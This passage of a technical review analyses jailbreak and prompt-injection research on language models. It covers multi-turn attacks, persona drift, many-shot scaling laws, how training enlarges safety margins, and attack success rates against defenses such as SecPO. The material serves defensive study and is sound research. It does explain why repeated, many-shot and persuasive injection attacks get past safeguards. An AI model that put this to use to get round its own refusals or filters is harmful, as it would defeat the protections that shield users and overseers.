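If conversations wear down a model's refusals, an attack over several turns should succeed more often than the same number of separate attempts. Many studies report large advantages for conversations. In *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attack succeeded on 86% of requests within five turns, compared with 35% in a single turn. But five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed 88% of the time. Because requests differ in difficulty, five separate attempts would probably succeed less often than that, so the conversation may still have had some advantage, though we can't tell how much from the published rates.

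*MultiBreak* (2026) compared single prompts and conversations at one attempt each, and found that conversations succeeded more often and that more turns helped. But one attempt at a conversation still gives the attacker more messages than a single prompt does. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that an apparent advantage may come from better prompts, better decisions about when to change direction or simply a larger search budget. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) instead measures time by the number of strategies an attacker has tried, which shows how much the attacker has searched. Results are even harder to compare across papers because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, papers use different requests, turn limits, judges and stopping rules. A fair comparison would use the same attacker and the same number of answers, and would vary only whether the conversation starts over after each answer.

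Conversations also show whether a jailbroken model stays jailbroken. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) found that models that had given one harmful answer could then answer related follow-up questions. But *SEMA-Auto* (2026) found that across four multi-turn attacks, 4% to 38% of conversations that included a harmful answer ended with a harmless one, depending on the attack, the requests and the judge. In some of these conversations, the judge may have mislabeled a harmless answer as harmful. If even some of the reversals are real, the harmful state is often easy to leave.

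### Return and hysteresis

Hysteresis, in which the model returns to its original persona by a different path than it left, would be the most direct evidence for two basins. A model's only memory within a conversation is the text in its context, so deleting the text that caused the drift removes its influence completely. The useful test is to keep that text in place and see whether the model still returns.

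Shnaidman (2026) ran such a test in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, using factual questions rather than harmful requests. A simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer, then told the model to ignore what it had said earlier. The tests covered seven open models and two sets of 500 questions, for 14 combinations. The results below are average probabilities of the wrong answer.

| Model and questions | Before pressure | Under pressure | After the request to ignore it |
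|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, common misconceptions | 10% | 93% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harder academic questions | 8% | 97% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B, harder academic questions | 9% | 92% | 75% |

Under a strict test of recovery, the request restored normal behavior in only 2 of the 14 combinations, while deleting the pressured turns restored it in all 14. In five of the worst cases, removing those turns gradually, starting with the strongest, reduced the excess probability of the wrong answer from 46 percentage points to 41, then 28, then almost zero.

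The remaining effect, which Shnaidman calls hysteresis, shows that behavior depends on what happened earlier, but it can be explained without a second basin. If the model treats the user's claims as evidence, as in the Bayesian account of many-shot jailbreaking, those claims still influence it after the user withdraws them. If there were a second basin, behavior should return suddenly once the pressure fell below some level. The average effect instead shrank in steps, although averages could hide sudden returns in individual cases. The study also used a single request to reset, not a series of ordinary turns that might slowly have outweighed the pressure.

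Lu and colleagues provide the closest example for persona drift. In one conversation, a jailbreak told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and Qwen's position dropped far from the assistant's range. It returned to that range after several ordinary requests for explanations. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign of an "Assistant attractor". But a model with no basin would also return if its position simply depended on each message.

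Even after Qwen was back in the assistant's range, it refused the next harmful question on only half of the attempts. Without a jailbreak attempt, the three models had given harmful answers no more than 4.5% of the time. Two conversations can therefore have similar positions on the axis but very different risks, so the axis misses part of the state. A developer who watched only this measure might conclude too early that a model had recovered. This evidence comes from one conversation, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

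*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 newer frontier models from 10 organizations in long coding sessions and also found substantial drift in some of them, mostly in how they described themselves and in their tone. The coding conversations that Lu and colleagues recorded stayed stable, but they lasted at most 15 turns. Replacing the conversation with a summary did not reliably undo the drift, but one message restating the intended character largely did. If these sessions have a second basin, a single message seems to be enough to move the model out of it.

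Language models have states that are hard to leave by chance. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), a model caught in a loop of repeated text escapes according to an Arrhenius law, because it draws each token from a Boltzmann distribution. The barrier grows as the loop continues, making escape less likely. Persona drift could reinforce itself similarly if out-of-character answers make further ones more likely, but nobody seems to have measured comparable waiting times for leaving the assistant character or returning to it.

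An experiment could do this by writing the user's messages in advance and replaying the conversation many times with different random seeds. Lu and colleagues replayed conversations with the original user messages to test their cap, and found that reusing the messages did not badly disrupt the conversations. If the model left its usual range at widely different turns, the likely cause would be chance, and if it left at the same turn nearly every time, the likely cause would be the messages. A test for hysteresis could make the messages gradually more emotional and then return to ordinary requests in the reverse order. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) proposes a suitable measure for emotional tone, the area between the outward path and the path back, which is zero for a process without memory. Because old messages still influence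 the model as evidence, a small area would not establish a basin. If the model stayed out of character through many ordinary requests and then returned abruptly, at a different turn in each replay, that would be much harder to explain without a basin.

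## How safety margins grow with training

Post-training creates most of a model's resistance to jailbreaks, so a developer who wants a larger safety margin might train the model more. The developer can reward refusals more strongly relative to the penalty for changing the model, run the training for more steps, or train against a wider range of attacks. The following calculations, which are based on idealized assumptions rather than measurements, predict that the margin grows differently in each case.

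### Stronger rewards

Reinforcement learning from human preferences usually maximizes

average reward − β · KL

KL divergence, another name for relative entropy, measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the model before this stage of training. The weight β (unrelated to the β of the trap model) sets the penalty for that movement. The best solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer y by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

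π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

This is the Boltzmann distribution again, with the reward as minus the energy and β as the temperature. If every harmful answer to a request has a reward D lower than every safe one, training divides the odds of a harmful answer by exp(D/β). When harmful answers are rare, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so the barrier rises by D/β and the number of attempts needed grows by a factor of exp(D/β). With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.5 raises the barrier by 5 and multiplies the attempts by 148, while a gap of 1 raises it by 10 and multiplies them by about 22,000.

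The exponential growth depends on three assumptions. Training has to reach the best solution, the same reward gap has to apply to the altered requests that an attacker sends, and every harmful answer has to receive the lower reward. Even a small violation of the last assumption limits the barrier. If the reward does not penalize answers that make up 1% of the original harmful probability, the barrier cannot rise by more than ln 100, or about 4.6, however large D/β becomes.

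The gap D probably also differs between requests, because raters penalize some harms more heavily than others. Halving β then doubles both the average rise in the barriers and the differences in that rise.

### More steps

Now suppose that a developer keeps the objective fixed and trains for longer. Let m be the log-odds of refusing a request, so that the probability of a harmful answer is 1/(1 + exp(m)). The logistic loss is ln(1 + exp(−m)), and its slope shrinks as refusals become more likely. If each step moves m by a learning rate η times that slope, then

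dm/dt = η / (1 + exp(m))

If training starts from even odds, the margin m after t steps satisfies m + exp(m) = 1 + ηt. After long training, m is close to ln(ηt), so the margin grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. The number of attempts needed for a jailbreak grows about linearly.

| Steps × learning rate | Log-odds of refusal | Chance of harm per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance of success |
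|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 1 in 97 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1 in 995 | 689 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 9,993 | 6,926 |

Ten times as much training makes a successful jailbreak take ten times as long. This is a poor result for the defender if an attempt takes less compute than a training step.

The result assumes a constant learning rate, a single request and a loss that acts directly on the log-odds. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, applies the logistic loss to β times the change in log-odds. In the same idealized setting, the log-odds then grow as (1/β) · ln t and the attempts needed grow as t^(1/β), much faster than linearly when β is small. If some of the labels favor the harmful answer, this growth stops once the log-odds have changed by D/β, as in the reward calculation, except that D is now the log-odds that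 a label favors the safe answer.

### A wider range of attacks

Both calculations concern attacks that resemble the training data. Suppose training misses a fraction u of the alterations an attacker might try, and each missed alteration still succeeds with probability q. A random attempt then succeeds with probability at least uq, however strong the training on the other alterations, so the barrier cannot exceed −ln(uq). If u is 1% and q is 10%, this limit is 6.9. Reducing u to 0.1% raises the limit to 9.2, but an attacker who learns to use only the missed alterations faces a barrier of 2.3 in both cases.

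*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of this kind in defenses against prompt injection. An earlier defense, Meta-SecAlign, used DPO to train models on simple, fixed injections. In a DPO run of this type on Llama 3.1 8B, the log-probability of the insecure training answers fell to about −400. An answer that unlikely would never appear by chance, but the figure covers only the exact wording of those answers. Prewritten injections succeeded against the Meta-SecAlign model on 1.8% of test cases. An attack that adapted to the model's responses succeeded on 89.1% within 800 attempts.

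Chen and colleagues made two changes. The first was adversarial training, in which another language model searched for injections that worked against the current version of the model. It made 240 attempts for each training example, and the strongest injection went into the training data. The second was a new loss function, SecPO, which changes the reference model in the KL penalty. DPO penalizes movement away from the undefended model's response to the injected text, and that response is often insecure. SecPO instead uses the undefended model's response to the same text with the injection removed.

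This should help because, by the reward calculation, training adds D/β to the reference model's log-odds of a secure answer, so a better reference raises the final barrier even if D and β stay the same. The gain equals how far the injection had shifted the undefended model's preference toward the insecure answer.

The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B. None of the three attack methods appeared in training.

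| Attack | DPO, simple injections | DPO, adversarial training | SecPO, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, 800 attempts | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Tree search, 800 attempts | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning, 10 attempts | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |

Average scores on six tests of usefulness hardly changed. For a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, Chen and colleagues reused the injections found for Llama. Adversarial training alone reduced the success rate of genetic search from 93.7% to 60.9%, while adding the new loss reduced it to 13.3%. The training objective can therefore matter as much as the choice of attacks.

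These are large gains against strong attacks, but they don't show how the margin would grow with more training. On a test with software agents, the attacks that still succeeded needed 227 queries on average, up from 109. This average leaves out attacks that had not succeeded after 800 attempts, so it understates the improvement. Many of the attacks that still succeeded presented the attacker's instruction as a necessary step in the user's task, a kind of persuasion that the training may not have covered well.

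The method also relies on a label that, in prompt injection, separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. Jailbreaks lack this separation because the harmful request comes from the user. For Best-of-N attacks, a developer might use the model's refusal of the plain request as the reference for altered versions of that request, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

### Why the spread of barriers matters

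Training can change the spread of the barriers as well as their mean. The next table shows the share of requests that survive for two hypothetical models whose barriers follow bell curves with the same mean of 6.

| Attempts | Spread of 0.5 | Spread of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| 10 | 97% | 90% |
| 100 | 76% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.003% | 5% |

When a model's barriers vary widely, some requests have very low barriers and are jailbroken after few attempts, so the model looks worse in a small test than one with a narrower spread. It looks better after a few hundred attempts, when the attacker has passed the average barrier and only unusually high ones remain. Biroli draws the same conclusion from the trap model and describes a wide spread as a way of fighting one extreme-value process with another.

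This result is limited as advice to developers because the comparison holds the mean barrier fixed, so very high barriers must be offset by low ones elsewhere. If a developer can raise the lowest barriers without reducing the others, the model becomes safer at every budget even though the spread shrinks. Survival also weights all requests equally, but a wide spread is much more attractive if the high barriers block requests for the most dangerous information than if they block requests for rude jokes.

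### One model before and after post-training

Biroli compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B under noise of the same strength (0.038), so the comparison directly measures how training changed the barriers. The mean barrier rose from 0.72 to 4.40, which corresponds to about 40 times as many attempts per successful jailbreak.

The spread also rose, from 0.32 to 1.76, which had a large effect on both ends of the attack curve. Under the bell-curve approximation, the instruction-tuned model gives a harmful answer on the first attempt to about 5% of requests, compared with 1.3% if its spread had stayed at 0.32. After 1,000 attempts, about 7% of requests still haven't produced a harmful answer, compared with 0.02% if the spread had not changed.

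Both obstacles in the trap model grew. The average fixed part of the barrier rose from 0.56 to 2.14, and the typical average height of the random ridge rose from about 0.13 to 8.1. The ridge grew much more, but it accounts for only slightly more than half of the total rise because an attacker can keep drawing new alterations until the ridge is low.

Safety training may not account for the whole difference in this comparison, because instruction tuning teaches a model much more than refusal. The base model's results come from only 100 requests, with 40 alterations each and 20 answers per alteration. They also rely on Granite, the judge that produced many false alarms on another Qwen model. If Granite's error rate differs between a base model's loose continuations and an assistant's answers, the factor of 40 could be far too high or too low.

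Two versions of one model are too few to show whether barriers grow in proportion to the reward, with the logarithm of the number of training steps, or in some other way. A developer could find out by saving checkpoints during training and fitting the barriers for each one, using the same requests, noise and judge. Separate training runs with different values of β would test the reward calculation.

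Comparing different models is a poor substitute. Llama's barrier is mostly random, while Gemma's is mostly fixed. Biroli points out that Llama was trained with DPO on a fixed set of answers, and Gemma with reinforcement learning on its own answers. This difference in training might explain the contrast, but the two models differ in many other ways. Biroli leaves open how training determines the five parameters.

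### Shifting barriers or stretching them

Training could raise a set of barriers by adding the same amount to each or by multiplying each by the same factor. The two cases lead to quite different attack curves.

Adding L to every high barrier has the opposite effect to many-shot examples. The attack curve keeps its shape, but the attacker needs exp(L) times as many attempts. Multiplying every barrier by f raises the number of attempts to the power f. With f = 2, a request that took about 100 attempts now takes about 10,000, and one that took 1,000 takes a million. The exponent of a power law falls from b to b/f, so extra attempts help the attacker less.

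In Qwen2.5-7B, the mean barrier grew by a factor of about 6 and the spread by a factor of 5.5, which looks much more like a stretch than a shift. This result also fits the reward calculation if the gap D differs between requests. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing each request's barrier before and after training. A pure stretch would keep the requests in the same order of difficulty, but differences in D could change that order.

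Training can also make the curve steeper. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, studied a mathematical model in which problems have different amounts of built-in randomness. An attempt succeeds when a random draw lands close enough to the trained system's prediction. After k attempts, the share of problems still unsolved falls roughly as k^(−b), where

b = min(b_max, γ)

The value of γ is inversely proportional to the system's average squared error, so it rises with more training data. Early in training, large errors make moderately hard problems behave like very hard ones. Further training removes these artificial hard cases and steepens the curve until b reaches a limit set by the intrinsically hard problems.

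Levi found the expected rise and plateau in simulations, in an image classifier, and in a small language model that learned mathematics from a larger one. These results contradict the idea that b is a fixed property of a task. Levi studied no jailbreaks, so the results do not show that safety training steepens the curve of a jailbreak attack. Training in mathematics reduces the number of very hard problems, whereas safety training aims to create more requests on which the attacker almost never succeeds, and more such requests should flatten the curve.

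General training may work against safety training, because a more capable model may produce a competent harmful answer more often once it complies. A developer who trains for both abilities and refusals could therefore see the exponent rise or fall.

### The margin in examples

Against many-shot jailbreaking, a safety margin is a number of examples, and training seems to increase it much less than it increases the number of attempts. In the Bayesian law, training that lowers the prior log-odds of compliance by L raises the number of examples needed to make the odds even by

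L / ln(P_c/P_r)

where the denominator is the evidence that each example supplies. The extra margin is proportional to L, whereas the number of repeated attempts needed grows as exp(L).

Under the power law with K = 0, the number of examples needed to lower the barrier to a chosen level is proportional to C^(1/α). The table applies both laws to the earlier worked examples. The power law starts from C = 8, and the Bayesian law starts from a prior of 1 in 10,000. Training adds the same amount to C as it subtracts from the prior log-odds. The last two columns give the number of examples needed for a 50% chance of success on one attempt.

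| Extra barrier from training | Repeated attempts needed | Examples, power law | Examples, Bayesian law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 133 | 97 |
| 2.3 | 10 times as many | 221 | 121 |
| 4.6 | 100 times as many | 331 | 145 |
| 13.8 | A million times as many | 991 | 242 |

Under the Bayesian law, 24 more examples are enough to cancel a tenfold reduction in the prior odds. The power law is more favorable to the developer, and so is Bigelow and colleagues' version of the Bayesian law, in which later examples carry less weight. But the number of examples needed does not grow exponentially with the extra barrier under either one.

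Anil and colleagues tracked the power law through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on ordinary conversations, and their measurements support this pessimistic picture. Both kinds of training lowered the probability of a harmful response to a prompt without examples, which raises C, but neither lowered the exponent α. The model became harder to jailbreak with short prompts, but additional examples took effect as fast as before.

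Training on the attack itself gave the same result. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless responses to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples, then tested it on prompts with up to 30. They also tried reinforcement learning on such prompts with a smaller version of Claude 2.0. In both cases, C rose while α stayed about the same. They saw no significant change in the floor K, though raising it would have protected the model at any prompt length. The pattern held when many-shot prompts made up as much as half of the reinforcement learning mix.

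A higher C may be enough to protect a model with a limited context window, because the prompt may run out of room before the attack works. But an attacker can add another jailbreak technique that lowers C again, so the protection depends on all the techniques used in the attack.

Arora and colleagues used the Bayesian law to study what training changes. They fine-tuned their small models on only one of the five random processes. Modest fine-tuning mostly changed the prior, which moved abruptly toward the favored process past a certain amount of data, and that amount was greater for larger models. With heavier training, the models also lost some of their knowledge of the other four processes. DPO affected that knowledge more than supervised fine-tuning did, and even damaged knowledge of the favored process. DPO also changed the shape of the curves, so all of the formulas fitted less well.

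Arora and colleagues then compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning lowered the prior probability of unsafe behavior, but enough examples still brought that behavior back. They suggest that developers may use too little computing power for instruction tuning, compared with pre-training, to change what the model knows.

This interpretation is plausible, but it doesn't explain Kim and colleagues' finding that harmless text weakened refusals only in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. A lower prior alone would not make harmless text act like evidence for compliance, so instruction tuning probably changed more than the prior.

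### Weakening the effect of each example

A developer could get a much larger margin by reducing the evidence in each example. If each example carries half as much evidence, the attacker needs twice as many examples, and if each carries none, no number of examples will work.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, seem to have achieved something close to this. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, a mixture of ordinary conversations, pattern-learning tasks and many-shot attacks that end with an appropriate response. Half of the attacks used the model's standard labels for user and assistant turns, and half used invented ones. On three of four test sets, the fine-tuned model no longer became more likely to give the harmful answer as the number of examples in the prompt grew. On the fourth, extra examples still helped the attacker, though less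 than before fine-tuning.

Given 48 examples of an assistant insulting the user, the original model responded appropriately only 3% or 4% of the time, depending on the judge, compared with 97% or 100% for the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model could still learn a harmless pattern from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than the original. However, judges preferred the original model's style in long ordinary conversations.

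This contradicts the finding that fine-tuning leaves the exponent unchanged. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to training on attacks with invented labels. Without those attacks, the training did not generalize. In Bayesian terms, the model may have learned that a conversation pasted into a user's message is weak evidence of how the assistant behaves.

The studies also differ in prompt length. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 65 examples for insults and 49 for harmful questions, so their tests with 48 examples stayed within the trained range. Anil and colleagues trained with at most ten examples and tested with three times as many. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that their context window of 8,192 tokens kept them from testing very long prompts. From the slope that remained on the most difficult test set, they estimate that the attack would start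 to work at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. Many current models accept far longer prompts. They also generated only one answer per prompt, always choosing the most likely token, so the results do not show how well the defense withstands repeated attempts.

### An impossibility result

Training may never be enough if the attacker can write prompts of any length. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model's text distribution as a mixture of a badly behaved component with weight w and a well-behaved component with weight 1 − w. They prove that if the two components are distinguishable and w is above zero, however small, some prompt can make the model behave almost like the bad component.

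The bad component is distinguishable from the good one if each new sentence drawn from it provides, on average, more than a fixed amount of evidence for it over the good one, no matter how many sentences came before. A prompt made of such sentences gradually shifts the weight to the bad component, as examples do in many-shot jailbreaking. Under further assumptions, the same can happen over several turns of a conversation or despite protective instructions at the start of the prompt. Choosing the best-behaved of several answers does not guarantee safety either.

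The first assumption is easy to satisfy because training normally lowers the probability of bad behavior without making it exactly zero. The second is harder to satisfy because evidence might stop accumulating after a while, or a model might learn to ignore bad behavior in text supplied by the user, as the fine-tuned Llama model partly did. The theorem also allows prompts of any length, whereas real models have a limited context window, and it does not cover separate filters that block an attack before the model answers.

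Within those limits, a developer can make the shortest successful prompt longer by lowering the prior, w. In the Bayesian formula, the prompt's length grows roughly as ln(1/w) divided by the evidence in each sentence. In the worked example, reducing the prior from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million raises the number of examples needed from 97 to 145. However, Wolf and colleagues report preliminary signs that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behavior more distinguishable, which would increase the evidence. If the same training also doubled the evidence in each example, the number needed would fall to about 72. The model would then refuse direct requests more reliably than before, but a shorter many-shot prompt would be enough to jailbreak it.
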